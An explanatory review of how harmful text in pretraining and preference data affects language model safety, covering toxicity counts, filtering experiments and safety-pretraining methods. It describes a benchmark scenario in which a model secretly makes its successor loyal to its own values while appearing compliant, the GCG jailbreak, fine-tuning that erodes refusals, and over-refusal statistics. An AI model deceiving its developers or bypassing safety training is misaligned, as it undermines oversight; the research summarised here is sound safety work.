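# Harmful content in language model training data: how it affects safety, and whether pretraining or preference data is the main source

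## How a language model is trained and where harmful text can enter

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Developers first train it on trillions of tokens of web pages, papers and code, then on a much smaller set of example conversations and ranked answers that turn it into an assistant. Some of this data is harmful. Web pages contain abuse, fraud and instructions for crimes, and conversation data contains requests for the same things, sometimes with answers. An assistant trained on this data may insult a user or help with a crime. Whether that behaviour comes mainly from the web text or from the ranked answers matters in practice, because cleaning trillions of tokens is a very different job from relabelling a few hundred thousand pairs of answers.

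### From web text to assistant

Most developers keep their training data secret. The Allen Institute for AI publishes all the training data for its Olmo models, so researchers who study such data often use them. The amounts below come from *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025).

| Stage | Amount in Olmo 3 | Who writes the text | What the model learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.93 trillion tokens | People on the web, academics, programmers | The next token |
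| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens | The same people, plus other models | The next token |
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | 2.15 million prompts with answers | Users, researchers and models (prompts); largely other models (answers) | The given answer |
| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | About 260,000 pairs | Other models (answers) | Which answer carries the better mark |
| Reinforcement learning | About 100,000 prompts (reasoning version) | The model in training | A score from a checker or a judge model |

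In pretraining, the model reads a passage and adjusts its parameters to make the actual next token more probable. The text needs no labels because it already contains the correct next token. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplies 76% of Olmo 3's pretraining tokens. Ettinger and colleagues cut 252.6 billion web documents to 9.7 billion. A blocklist of web addresses removes spam and adult sites. The other filters they describe check length, symbols, repetition, language and general quality, but not whether a page is hateful or dangerous. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar approach for a much larger open model, with 23.8 trillion tokens of data. Its filters target sexual content and personal data, while filters tailored to individual harms are only planned for later models.

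Midtraining keeps the next-token objective but uses selected data, with 100 billion tokens for Olmo 3 and 950 billion, in two parts, for Beam. Much of Olmo 3's midtraining data is mathematics, code and synthetic questions and answers. It also includes 1.1 billion tokens from the SFT collection of an earlier project, Tülu 3. The Olmo team reuses Tülu 3's safety prompts in post-training, so the base model has probably been trained on harmful requests alongside refusals before post-training starts. This overlap between pretraining data and assistant data makes it harder to determine how much each contributes to harmful behavior.

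Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate a given answer to a given prompt. About 110,000 of Olmo 3's 2.15 million SFT prompts come from three safety collections, and another 300,000 come from WildChat, a log of real conversations with chatbots. Developers often include harmful requests on purpose. At Reflection, researchers train a model, look for prompts that make it give a harmful answer or refuse needlessly, and add those prompts to the data for the next round. A model that is shown the company's safety policy then drafts answers, and a judge model removes drafts that comply with harmful requests or refuse harmless ones. Some conversations keep an earlier harmful answer so that the model learns to recover from it, and the model is trained to imitate only the last turn.

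The older way to use people's preferences has two steps. First, a reward model, usually another language model, learns from human comparisons to score answers. Then the assistant writes its own answers, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The scores can be wrong. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) used a reward model that agreed with the recorded preference on 69% of held-out pairs. Reflection has five people label each comparison of general answer quality, averages the three labels that agree most, and calibrates its reward model to the result. For safety, it relies on a judge model and uses five harmful requests for every harmless one. Harm can enter at this stage even if the dataset contains no harmful documents, because the model can write a bad answer itself and a mistaken score can reinforce it.

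DPO trains directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Most of Olmo 3's pairs involve no human ranking. For many of them, a large model writes the chosen answer and a very small one writes the rejected answer. For others, a judge model compares several answers and the worst becomes the rejected one. About 27,000 pairs have prompts from the safety collections. Preferring the larger model's answer is reasonable for mathematics, where that model is usually right, but less obviously sound for safety. If the large model complies with a harmful request and the small one refuses, this rule marks compliance as better.

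### The parts of a preference pair

Suppose the prompt in a preference record asks how to get into a neighbour's email account. The chosen answer declines, and the rejected answer gives working steps. The prompt and the rejected answer are harmful, but the record is a good safety example because training on it favours the refusal over the steps. A filter that deleted every record containing harmful text would delete the records that teach refusal. Rejected answers can also be bad for reasons unrelated to safety. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues deliberately left rejected answers unfiltered because they expected that a wrong answer might provide a useful contrast.

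When the chosen answer in a pair is harmful, the model learns to favour harmful text. Li and colleagues ran an automatic toxicity classifier over about 100,000 pairs from Anthropic's HH ("helpful and harmless") dataset, a standard collection of human preferences. The classifier rated 5.7% of the chosen answers as highly toxic, against 8.6% of the rejected ones. The chosen answers are less toxic on average, but they can still be harmful because people were only picking the better of two answers.

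The stages use different parts of the pair. In the setup that Li and colleagues studied, SFT trains the model to imitate only the chosen answers. Their explanation is that the model learns toxicity from those answers during SFT, and training on pairs then reduces it. Toxicity in their four models rose slightly after SFT and fell afterwards, which is consistent with this explanation. However, the changes were small enough to be noise, so they are only weak evidence for it.

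No text filter can detect swapped labels, which are another fault. If the two labels in the email example were swapped, every word would stay the same, but the pair would train the model to give the steps.

### Four outcomes and what their measures miss

"Unsafe output" covers at least four things: toxic language, harmful compliance, hazardous knowledge and broad misalignment. These don't always occur together. For example, a model can give instructions for making a nerve agent in polite language, and a model that swears at its users may lack the information needed to give such instructions.

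To measure **toxicity**, researchers usually have the model continue a set of sentence openings and use a classifier to score the results from 0 to 1. Li and colleagues report *expected maximum toxicity*. They draw five continuations per opening, keep the highest score, and average these maxima over about 1,200 openings chosen because they easily elicit abuse. The result describes bad cases rather than typical ones. It also depends on the number of draws, since an extra continuation can raise the maximum but never lower it, so studies that sample differently are not directly comparable. The classifier responds mostly to wording, so it gives a polite phishing email a low score.

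The usual measure of **harmful compliance** is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model answers. Beam refuses or steers away from 88.9% of harmful requests in Reflection's own tests, so its rate is about 11%. A model that refuses everything would score a perfect zero, so Reflection also reports that Beam complies with 81.5% of harmless requests. Improving one of these figures tends to worsen the other. During reinforcement learning, the model that Reflection trained for safety got 8.3% better at refusing harmful requests and 10.5% worse at answering harmless ones, both in relative terms. The attack success rate doesn't measure the quality of the answers. Reflection's scoring rule counts any answer to a harmful request as a failure, whether or not the answer would work.

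Tests for **hazardous knowledge** are more like exams. One that Reflection uses has 200 questions on molecular biology, each with four to ten statements, and gives credit only when the model picks every correct statement and no incorrect one. Beam scored 48.5%, and a score of 33% is already above the median expert's. The test covers ordinary laboratory knowledge that dangerous work would build on, and Reflection adds more specialised tests on viruses and other pathogens. A high score does not establish that a model could guide someone through a laboratory procedure. A low score can also mislead, because three of Reflection's four knowledge tests count a refusal as a wrong answer even when the model knows the right one.

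**Broad misalignment** is the hardest of the four to define. It means a general tendency to deceive, seek power or resist correction, whatever the topic. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) built 4,174 scenario questions, each with one aligned action and one misaligned action that would be useful for many possible goals. In one scenario, the model is designing its own successor. It can make the successor faithful to the developers' specification, or loyal to the model's own values while appearing to follow the specification. The score is the share of misaligned choices, averaged over eight prompt formats because wording and the order of the options affect the answer. It measures how a model predicts an AI assistant will behave when given two options in a single turn, but not what the same model would do over hours of work with real tools.

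One round of training can move these measures in different directions. In experiments by Li and colleagues, preference training barely changed toxicity and made the models better at recognising immoral acts, but increased their agreement with stereotyped statements by 150%. Tice and colleagues point out that Olmo 3's post-training safety data is mostly about misuse and toxic language, with little on deception or power-seeking. There is no strong reason to expect such data to fix all four problems at once.

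### Three meanings of "the source"

Even with the outcome fixed, "where did this come from?" can be three different questions.

Models often first learn a behaviour in pretraining. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) compared 18 base models with their post-trained versions. A simple classifier could already tell harmful requests from harmless ones by reading the base models' internal activity, and post-training brought no systematic improvement in this. Post-training did change the link to refusal, by making the internal components that write the refusal signal much more specific to it. The models could therefore recognise harmful requests before post-training taught them to act on that recognition. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) found a similar pattern for cognitive biases, the human-like errors of judgement that models also make. When the researchers swapped instruction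 datasets between models, the biases mostly stayed with the pretrained model. This evidence is suggestive at most, because errors of judgement are not harmful compliance.

The only sure way to find out whether deleting some training data would remove a behaviour is to retrain the model without that data. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, researchers removed the SFT examples that several methods had identified as the source of a broad behaviour. This often worked no better than removing examples at random, or worked worse. *Where do LLM values come from* also points out that every behaviour has some most influential training example, so finding one does not show that removing it would remove the behaviour.

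The same question can be asked about a whole training stage. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) defines a stage's effect as the finished model's score on some input minus the score of a hypothetical model that skipped that stage's updates but went through all the others. This definition works well for a round of fine-tuning but is close to trivial when applied to all of pretraining, because a model that skipped pretraining would not produce fluent text, harmful or harmless.

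Testing the model before and after each stage is enough to show which stage last made a behaviour more probable. Goodfire's *Probe based data attribution* gives a clear example from OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. When asked for a message of no more than 50 words spreading false information about a competitor, the model refuses after SFT but complies after DPO.

In other cases, the result depends on the measure. *Where do LLM values come from* used questions that set one value against another to track the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through its training, and found that SFT made it safer and DPO made it less safe. On the developers' safety benchmarks, the same model's score barely changed, from 89.5 after SFT to 89.9 after DPO, though the 32-billion-parameter version's score fell from 92.1 to 88.9. Goodfire's *Predictive data debugging* may help explain the mismatch. It found that DPO on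 this data weakened the models' resistance to *certain* harmful requests, which an average over many kinds of request can hide.

The three answers can differ widely, even in an ordinary case. In a hypothetical example, a café owner asks an assistant for ten glowing reviews from made-up customers, and the assistant writes them.

- The model learned what a glowing review looks like in pretraining, from millions of mostly honest ones. Deleting the fakes among them would change little.
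- The SFT data includes a few hundred marketing conversations in which an assistant makes up testimonials. After SFT, the model agrees to such requests one time in five. Retrain without those conversations and it almost never agrees, even at the end of training.
- The DPO pairs never mention reviews, but they favour full answers over short ones, and a refusal is short. After DPO, the model agrees one time in two.

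The model first learned the skill from web text, deleting the testimonials would remove the behaviour, and DPO was the last stage to make it more likely. This increase during DPO is realistic. Reflection could forecast which bad habits would grow during reinforcement learning from how common the habit was after SFT and how strongly the reward favoured it. A developer who looked only at where the rate last rose would rework the DPO pairs, bring the rate back to one in five, and leave the testimonials in the training data.

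## How much harmful text pretraining corpora contain, and what base models do with it

Estimates of how much of a web corpus is harmful range from about 2% to 24%, and both figures come from versions of the same corpus. Researchers use automatic methods because nobody can read billions of pages, and the choice of method seems to affect the estimate more than the choice of corpus.

### Three ways to count

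The easiest method is to search for words on a list. C4, a widely used corpus built from a 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, originally excluded every page that contained any entry from a public list of obscene words. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, applied the list to a copy of C4 without that filter, and it removed 21% of the data. A word list can't distinguish an abusive page from one that quotes abuse. Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, built a search engine for web training data and often ran into this problem. Among their top results for "vaccines cause autism" is a parenting site explaining that the measles vaccine does not cause autism. A search for a rude German phrase meaning "shut up" brings up a band's souvenir mug. The counts also depend on whether the search allows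 for misspellings. In Swiss German text, an average entry from a list of slurs and insults had 15 exact matches, but 520 when misspellings were included.

A toxicity classifier scores the text as a whole. The usual choice is Perspective API, which Google's Jigsaw unit trained on online comments. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) read 100 web documents themselves and agreed with Perspective 88% of the time. They also note that it is known to overrate the toxicity of sentences that mention a minority ("I'm a gay man") and of text in African American English.

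The share of text counted as toxic also depends on the cut-off score. Longpre and colleagues found that deleting pages that score above 0.95 removes 2% of C4, while a cut-off of 0.5 removes 24% and 0.3 removes 39%. Gehman and colleagues used 0.5 on two corpora of pages linked from Reddit and counted only 4.3% and 2.1% as toxic. C4 without its word filter may well be more toxic than those corpora, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. There is no obvious way to score a long page with a classifier built for short comments, and averaging over the page will give a very different total from using the score of its worst passage.

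The third method is to have a language model label each page. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, prompted GPT-4o to separate *toxic* pages, which promote harm, from *topical* ones, which discuss it, such as news reports or advice on preventing suicide. They labelled a million pages from each of three corpora. Toxic pages made up 4.1% of Common Crawl, 2.1% of C4 and 3.9% of FineWeb, a newer filtered corpus. Topical pages made up 3.4%, 6.8% and 10.6%, respectively. So in C4 and FineWeb, the two filtered corpora, a developer would probably want to keep most pages on harmful subjects.

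Two experts labelled 491 pages by hand as a check. They agreed with 87% of GPT-4o's toxic labels. GPT-4o found 79% of the pages they considered toxic, while Perspective found 51%. The result depends heavily on the model used. With the same instructions, Gemini 2 Flash found 55% of the toxic pages and a version of DeepSeek's R1 found 3%.

### Classifier error and the Dolma 3 estimate

The most detailed recent count covers Dolma 3, Olmo 3's pretraining corpus. For an experiment on teaching values during pretraining, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, ran a safety classifier called SafeLM over a random sample of about 1.15 trillion tokens. SafeLM scores each document from 0 (safe) to 5 (severe), and they treated scores of 3 and above as harmful. After they removed duplicates, 77.4% of documents scored 0 and 4.7% scored 3 or more. Olmo's developers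 had already filtered the corpus before this count.

Minder and colleagues then had Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model, rescore samples of the flagged documents. Of 975 documents that SafeLM had scored 5, Claude scored 2.7% at 5 and 61% at 0 or 1. Many of these were domain registration records, chemical safety sheets, spam or source code. Claude also lowered the scores of 85% of the sampled documents that SafeLM had scored 3 and 98% of those it had scored 4.

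A document that drops from 3 falls below the harm threshold. One that drops from 4 may stop at 3 and still count. The published figures therefore give a range:

| SafeLM score | Share of documents | Share of these still at 3 or above on Claude's scoring | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7% | 15% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 2% to 100% | 0.02% to 1.0% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 3% to 39% | 0.03% to 0.4% |
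| All flagged | 4.7% | | About 0.5% to 1.8% |

So the second scoring cuts the estimate by more than half, and possibly by 90%. Claude's scores aren't ground truth either, and a stricter judge would give a different range.

The range also leaves out everything that SafeLM missed. The true share of harmful documents is a sum of two products:

true share = (flagged share × fraction of flagged documents that are harmful) + (unflagged share × fraction of unflagged documents that are harmful)

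The audit covered only the first product. The second applies to 95.3% of the corpus, so even a small miss rate matters a lot. If 1% of the unflagged documents are harmful, they add almost one percentage point, which would triple the low estimate. Minder and colleagues could tolerate false alarms because a wrongly flagged document only received an unnecessary comment, but counting false alarms would inflate an estimate of how much harmful text there is.

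The 87% agreement that Mendu and colleagues report has a related weakness. Up to a third of their hand-labelled pages were toxic, compared with a few percent of the web, and false alarms inflate the estimate more when harmful pages are rare. Suppose 200 of 10,000 pages are harmful. A classifier that finds 160 of them and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,800 will flag 356 pages. The estimated share would be 3.6% instead of 2%, and more than half of the flagged pages would be harmless.

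Even the lowest of these percentages can mean a lot of text. By Claude's scoring, about 0.04% of the documents in Dolma 3 are both flagged and severe. Minder and colleagues trained on a part of Dolma 3 with roughly 500 million documents, which would include around 200,000 such documents at that rate.

### What base models write

In 2020, Gehman and colleagues tested GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3, and two modes of CTRL, one for web text and one for Wikipedia. They first had each model generate passages of up to 20 tokens without a prompt. For all five, the expected maximum toxicity passed 0.5 within 100 samples, and for most it passed 0.9 within 1,000.

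When GPT-2 generated 25 passages, at least one was toxic 33% of the time. This is a better guide to how often a model is toxic, and it works out at about 1.6% of passages. At that rate, 100 passages would include a toxic one about 80% of the time. The same classifier rated 4.3% of the documents in WebText, GPT-2's training corpus, as toxic. The 1.6% and 4.3% rates are close enough to suggest that the model was roughly imitating its data, although the first is for 20-token passages and the second for whole documents.

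Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Gehman and colleagues continued GPT-2's pretraining on about 150,000 documents, which were non-toxic in one run and toxic in the other. The chance that at least one of 25 generated passages was toxic fell from 33% to 9% after training on non-toxic documents and rose to 93% after training on toxic ones. Both runs used the same starting model and procedure, so the data must account for the difference.

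The RealToxicityPrompts paper then tested the models on its set of 100,000 sentence openings from web pages, drawing 25 continuations for each. The chance of at least one toxic continuation was between 44% and 60% after a harmless opening, and between 82% and 90% after a toxic one. CTRL's Wikipedia mode had clearly been the least toxic without a prompt, but with harmless openings it was only slightly better than the others (44%, against 48% for GPT-2). Setting a model to write in a clean style doesn't remove what it has learned from the rest of its data, and a few words of context can bring that out.

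Base models from 2024 still produced toxic text from non-toxic openings. Mendu and colleagues built a successor test, HAVOC, from 10,376 openings, cutting each source passage at the point most likely to lead to a harmful continuation. It covers sexual content, self-harm, crime and misinformation as well as abuse. They generated one continuation per opening from each of six base models in the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Mistral families. On average, 12% of the continuations were toxic when the opening was not, about twice the rate they measured with the 2020 openings. The results varied little between models, although the largest had 27 times as many parameters as the smallest.

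When the opening was itself toxic, the rate was 76%. That figure is probably too high, because GPT-4o judged the opening and continuation together, so a toxic opening could get the whole text labeled toxic even if the continuation was harmless. The 12% rate also isn't comparable to the 44% to 60% from 2020, which counted the worst of 25 attempts. Neither test measures whether a model complies with harmful requests.

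### The cost of filtering

If the data causes the toxicity, removing the toxic text should reduce it. Longpre and colleagues tested this by pretraining models with 1.5 billion parameters on differently filtered versions of C4. They measured how often each model wrote toxic text and, after fine-tuning, how well it recognised toxic text and answered ordinary questions. The changes below are relative to a model trained on the unfiltered data.

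| What they removed | Data removed | Toxic generation | Recognising toxicity | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective score above 0.95 | 2% | 0% | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| Above 0.9 | 5% | −9% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Above 0.7 | 14% | −24% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Above 0.5 | 24% | −35% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Above 0.3 | 39% | −52% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| Pages with a listed word | 21% | −26% | −1.8% | Not reported |
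| The *least* toxic pages | 8% | +16% | +1.4% | +1.7% |

Filtering clearly reduces toxic output, but no cut-off eliminates it. When 39% of the data was removed, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a harmless opening was toxic fell from 42% to 20%. The word list reduced toxicity less than the classifier, Perspective, for a similar amount of deleted text, but Perspective had an advantage because it also graded the output.

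The performance losses are modest except at the strictest setting, and they may partly come from training on less data. The loss in recognition is more notable because content moderation depends on detecting abuse, and a model that has seen little abuse is worse at detecting it. Longpre and colleagues concluded that developers should protect this ability during pretraining and reduce toxic output later. They trained only one model per filter, so the smaller differences in the table may be noise.

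They also tested a quality filter, which keeps pages resembling Wikipedia and books. Removing the lowest-quality 9% of C4 improved question answering by 2.5% but increased toxic generation by 7%. One likely reason is that books score well for quality and contain a lot of profanity and sex. That can't be the whole explanation, because removing the highest-quality pages also increased toxic generation. A developer therefore can't count on a quality filter to make a model safer.

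### Labelling harmful text instead of deleting it

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, looked for a way to let a model learn from toxic text without imitating it. The method that worked best was conditional training, which has five steps:

1. Split every training document into sentences.
2. Score each sentence with a toxicity classifier.
3. Put a marker in front of each sentence, meaning "good" if the score is acceptable and "bad" if it isn't.
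4. Pretrain as usual on the text with its markers.
5. When the finished model is to write something, start it off with the "good" marker.

Ordinary pretraining maximises log p(x₁, …, xₙ), the log-probability of the sentences in a document. Conditional training maximises log p(c₁, x₁, …, cₙ, xₙ), where each c is a marker placed before a sentence. The model still learns to predict toxic sentences, but it learns to associate them with the "bad" marker. Gehman and colleagues tried a similar method in 2020, with one marker per document and only in a late extra phase of pretraining, and it barely helped. Korbak and colleagues found that marking individual sentences worked substantially better.

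The models were small, with 124 million parameters and 3.3 billion tokens of training text. Average toxicity fell from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining to 0.0011 with conditional training. Deleting the worst documents also worked well, but conditional training reduced toxicity more and stayed closer to the ordinary model on language benchmarks. Conditional training didn't make the models safe against a determined attacker. When another language model wrote prompts designed to provoke abuse and refined them over ten rounds, the toxicity of the answers kept rising without levelling off.

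Korbak and colleagues also tested whether pretraining normally and fixing the behaviour afterwards works as well. They pretrained models normally on 50% or 90% of the data, then used conditional training for the rest. Neither became as clean as the model trained with markers from the start. In a parallel experiment, the score for leaking personal information was 0.0013 with markers throughout, 0.0018 with markers for the second half and 0.0023 with markers for the last tenth (lower is better). It also took ten rounds of attack to bring the model with markers throughout to the score that a fine-tuned model reached after one.

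This may be evidence that early training leaves habits that are hard to remove, but the models that started late also saw fewer markers in total. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of starting early from the effect of more labelled text. The fine-tuning also used further web text with markers, rather than the example conversations and preference pairs that developers use today. Korbak and colleagues tried reinforcement learning but left it out because they couldn't get competitive results.

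### What developers filter now

Toxicity filters have not been standard. Longpre and colleagues list 17 well-known models, from BERT to LLaMA. All had some kind of quality filter, but only T5, LaMDA, Chinchilla and BLOOM had one for toxic or explicit content. Toxic text can also be labelled rather than removed. Korbak and colleagues mention that Google labelled a fraction of PaLM 2's pretraining data, with good results for toxicity.

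Recent developers that describe their web data in detail, such as the Olmo team and Reflection, still mostly target sexual content. Counts by Mendu and colleagues suggest that this approach misses pages that encourage self-harm, including extreme dieting. Such pages make up 0.9% of Common Crawl but 1.6% of FineWeb, while the share of toxic sexual pages falls from 2.2% to 0.9%. The share of self-harm pages rises because filtering removes a lot of other material, such as shopping sites.

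Accuracy is a bigger obstacle to broader filters than computing time. Minder and colleagues scored their whole sample of Dolma 3 in about 579 hours of processor time on modern AI chips, a tiny fraction of what pretraining a large model takes. But if a developer deleted everything that SafeLM flags in Dolma 3, between 60% and 90% of the deleted documents would be harmless by Claude's scoring.

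## Whether removing harmful documents from pretraining makes the finished model safer

Filtering pretraining data makes base models less toxic, but few people use a model before it has gone through SFT and preference training. A less toxic base model does not necessarily become a safer assistant. On current evidence, the effect on safety depends on what the filter removes. Removing documents about a narrow technical subject left models without that knowledge and slow to learn it, even when researchers tried to teach them. But models trained without abusive or generally harmful text were often harder to make safe afterwards. Most of this evidence comes from models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

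### Adding toxic text on purpose

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen et al., 2025) suggests that a model trained on little toxic text represents toxicity only vaguely and mixes it up with unrelated concepts. Suppressing toxicity would also damage those concepts. If so, more toxic text in pretraining could make toxicity easier to remove later.

The argument relies on a common picture of how neural networks store concepts. Each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of the network's internal activity. There are more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. Li, Chen and colleagues define the *entanglement* of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

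Eᵢ = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

Here vᵢ is a vector of length 1 in the concept's direction. Entanglement is 0 if that direction is perpendicular to all the others, and 1 if it lies along the same line as another. With N concepts in M dimensions and N > M, the most entangled concept has an entanglement of at least √((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)).

The first experiment trained a tiny network with four internal dimensions on artificial sequences from three generators with four states each. With 12 concepts in four dimensions, the lower limit on entanglement is √(8/44), or about 0.43. One generator supplied less data than the other two. When its share was very small, its concepts were more entangled than the others. As its share grew, their entanglement fell towards the average for the other concepts, about 0.8.

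The main experiment used Olmo-1B, an early Olmo model with about a billion parameters. The researchers trained every version on the same amount of clean text from C4, and added text from the forum 4chan as 0% to 25% of the total, in steps of five percentage points. The training sets ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. The researchers trained each version twice, with different random seeds.

To measure how clearly a model represented toxicity, the researchers trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity, to tell toxic statements from harmless ones. They trained one on each of the model's 384 attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. On average, the probes were about one percentage point more accurate in the model with 25% 4chan text than in the clean model. This gain is small, but more heads also had very accurate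 probes, and one of the detoxification methods uses only the heads with the most accurate probes. General ability barely changed. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects where guessing scores 25%, accuracy was 31.2% with no 4chan text and 32.8% with 20%.

Li, Chen and colleagues then tried to make the models less toxic in four ways. They added an instruction to be respectful, *steered* the model by pushing the activity of 30 attention heads away from the toxic direction while it writes, and applied SFT and DPO with general assistant data. Perspective API scored the outputs for toxicity from 0 to 100 on 3,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and 3,000 from ToxiGen, whose toxic prompts target 13 demographic groups. The loss in the table measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text, so a rise means the treatment has damaged the model.

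| Treatment | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
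| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan data was clearly more toxic than the clean model. After any of the treatments, it was less toxic than the clean model given the same treatment. The difference was large for DPO but small enough to be noise for SFT. The researchers picked the 10% version because it did best under steering on these same tests, which makes the result look slightly better than it is. However, the versions with 5%, 15% and 20% were also less toxic than the clean model after both SFT and DPO, so the result doesn't depend on that choice.

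The same steering setting damaged the 4chan model more than the clean model, so it is fairer to compare steering rows with similar losses. With medium steering (loss 2.85), the 4chan model is far less toxic on ToxiGen than the clean model with strong steering (loss 2.88), at 8.2 against 19.8, but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts, at 14.3 against 13.3. At the weaker settings, the 4chan model is less toxic on both.

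A test of harmful compliance was less conclusive. The test used GCG, an attack that automatically searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to a harmful request. Without steering, the attack succeeded on about 80% of 200 requests against each model. With strong steering, it succeeded on 46% for the clean model and 38.5% for the 4chan model. With only 200 requests, that gap could be due to chance, and strong steering had also damaged the 4chan model more than the clean one.

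The experiment by Li, Chen and colleagues is good evidence that toxic text can help later detoxification, but it can't establish how much toxic text a large developer should keep. They overstate the result when they call it a definitive answer to whether developers should filter toxic data. Olmo 3's pretraining corpus is more than 200 times the size of their largest training set. They scored outputs only with Perspective, which overrates the toxicity of sentences that mention minorities. This is a particular problem with ToxiGen, where a model could lower its score by avoiding any mention of minorities. The training mixture is also artificial. A tenth of the text came from one forum, whereas Mendu and colleagues found that about 4% of Common Crawl pages were toxic, and those pages were of many kinds.

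### Rewriting harmful pages instead of dropping them

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, studied harmful compliance in assistants with 1.7 billion parameters. Their project produced the classifier that Minder and colleagues later ran over Dolma 3, which scores pages from 0 (safe) to 5. They made five changes to pretraining:

1. They kept only the web pages that scored 0.
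2. A language model rewrote pages that scored 1 to 3, keeping the facts but explaining what was harmful. For example, it turned a bare web page about a postcard of a 1920 lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what lynchings were.
3. Pages that scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which someone makes a harmful request and an assistant declines and gives a reason.
4. A language model turned those dialogues into educational articles about why such requests are wrong.
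5. Harmful text went into the corpus with a special tag scattered through it, at 5% of positions. When the finished model writes, a search procedure compares several possible continuations. At each step it discards the half that are most likely to lead to the tag.

All the models then had the same SFT, which included refusals of harmful requests. After this, every model complied with almost no harmful requests, including the one that had read raw web text. Differences appeared only when Maini and colleagues fine-tuned the models again, on harmless school mathematics problems. This eroded the refusals, but by different amounts:

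| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after mathematics fine-tuning | Change from previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% | |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% | +5.0 points |
| With rewritten pages | 33.6% | −10.2 |
| With refusal dialogues | 25.1% | −8.5 |
| With moral education articles | 20.0% | −5.1 |
| With tags and the search procedure | 8.4% | −11.6 |

The fall from 38.8% to 8.4% therefore means that safety training lasted better. Immediately after safety training, the models performed almost the same on these tests.

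Filtering was the only ingredient Maini and colleagues tested alone, and it increased the attack success rate. They added each of the others to a mixture that already contained the earlier ones, so its effect might differ in another order. They credit moral education with the largest gain, but in their figures it has the smallest of the four reductions. The last row combines two changes, because the search procedure only works on a model that has learned the tag. In a separate comparison, they introduced the tag only during fine-tuning, and the attack success rate was about 30% instead of 8%.

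The safest model was trained on harmful text that carried a warning. This resembles the finding by Korbak and colleagues that marking toxic sentences worked better than deleting the worst documents. The safer model lost little general ability. Models trained on the four data mixtures averaged between 42.7% and 43.5% on nine standard benchmarks, and the extra safety did not make them more likely to refuse harmless requests that merely sounded harmful.

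Much of the same team later tested when to introduce the rewritten pages and refusals (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*). They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. Some models received this material from the start, some trained on only safe text for the first 20% or 60% of training before it was added, and others trained on only safe text throughout. With ordinary sampling, the base models trained on only safe text throughout were the least safe, and those that switched after 20% or 60% were the safest. With the tag-based search procedure, introducing the material from the start worked best.

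The poor result for safe-only training fits the earlier finding, but its cause is unclear. Those models were trained without the refusal dialogues and without information about harm, and either omission could explain the result. The amount of extra safety data can't explain the whole pattern, because the models that received the most weren't the safest under ordinary sampling.

### Removing a subject

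In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) had the narrower aim of building a model that would lack knowledge relevant to biological weapons even after someone downloaded it and tried to put the knowledge back. Anyone can retrain a model whose parameters are public, and a few hundred steps or fewer are often enough to undo the usual safety training.

For safety reasons they worked with proxy knowledge, meaning facts about viruses and laboratory methods that are fairly harmless but close to dangerous ones. Their filter has two stages:

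1. A program looks for terms from a list that a language model had extracted from 24,453 papers on the subject. About 91% of documents contain too few of these terms to need any further check.
2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and decides which of them really concern the proxy knowledge.

The whole filtering process took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. For the main models' pretraining on 500 billion tokens, O'Brien and colleagues removed every document the word list flagged, 8.4% of the total. They used the second stage, the classifier, only for one model's final 50 billion tokens, where it reduced the share of documents removed from 9.4% to 5.0%.

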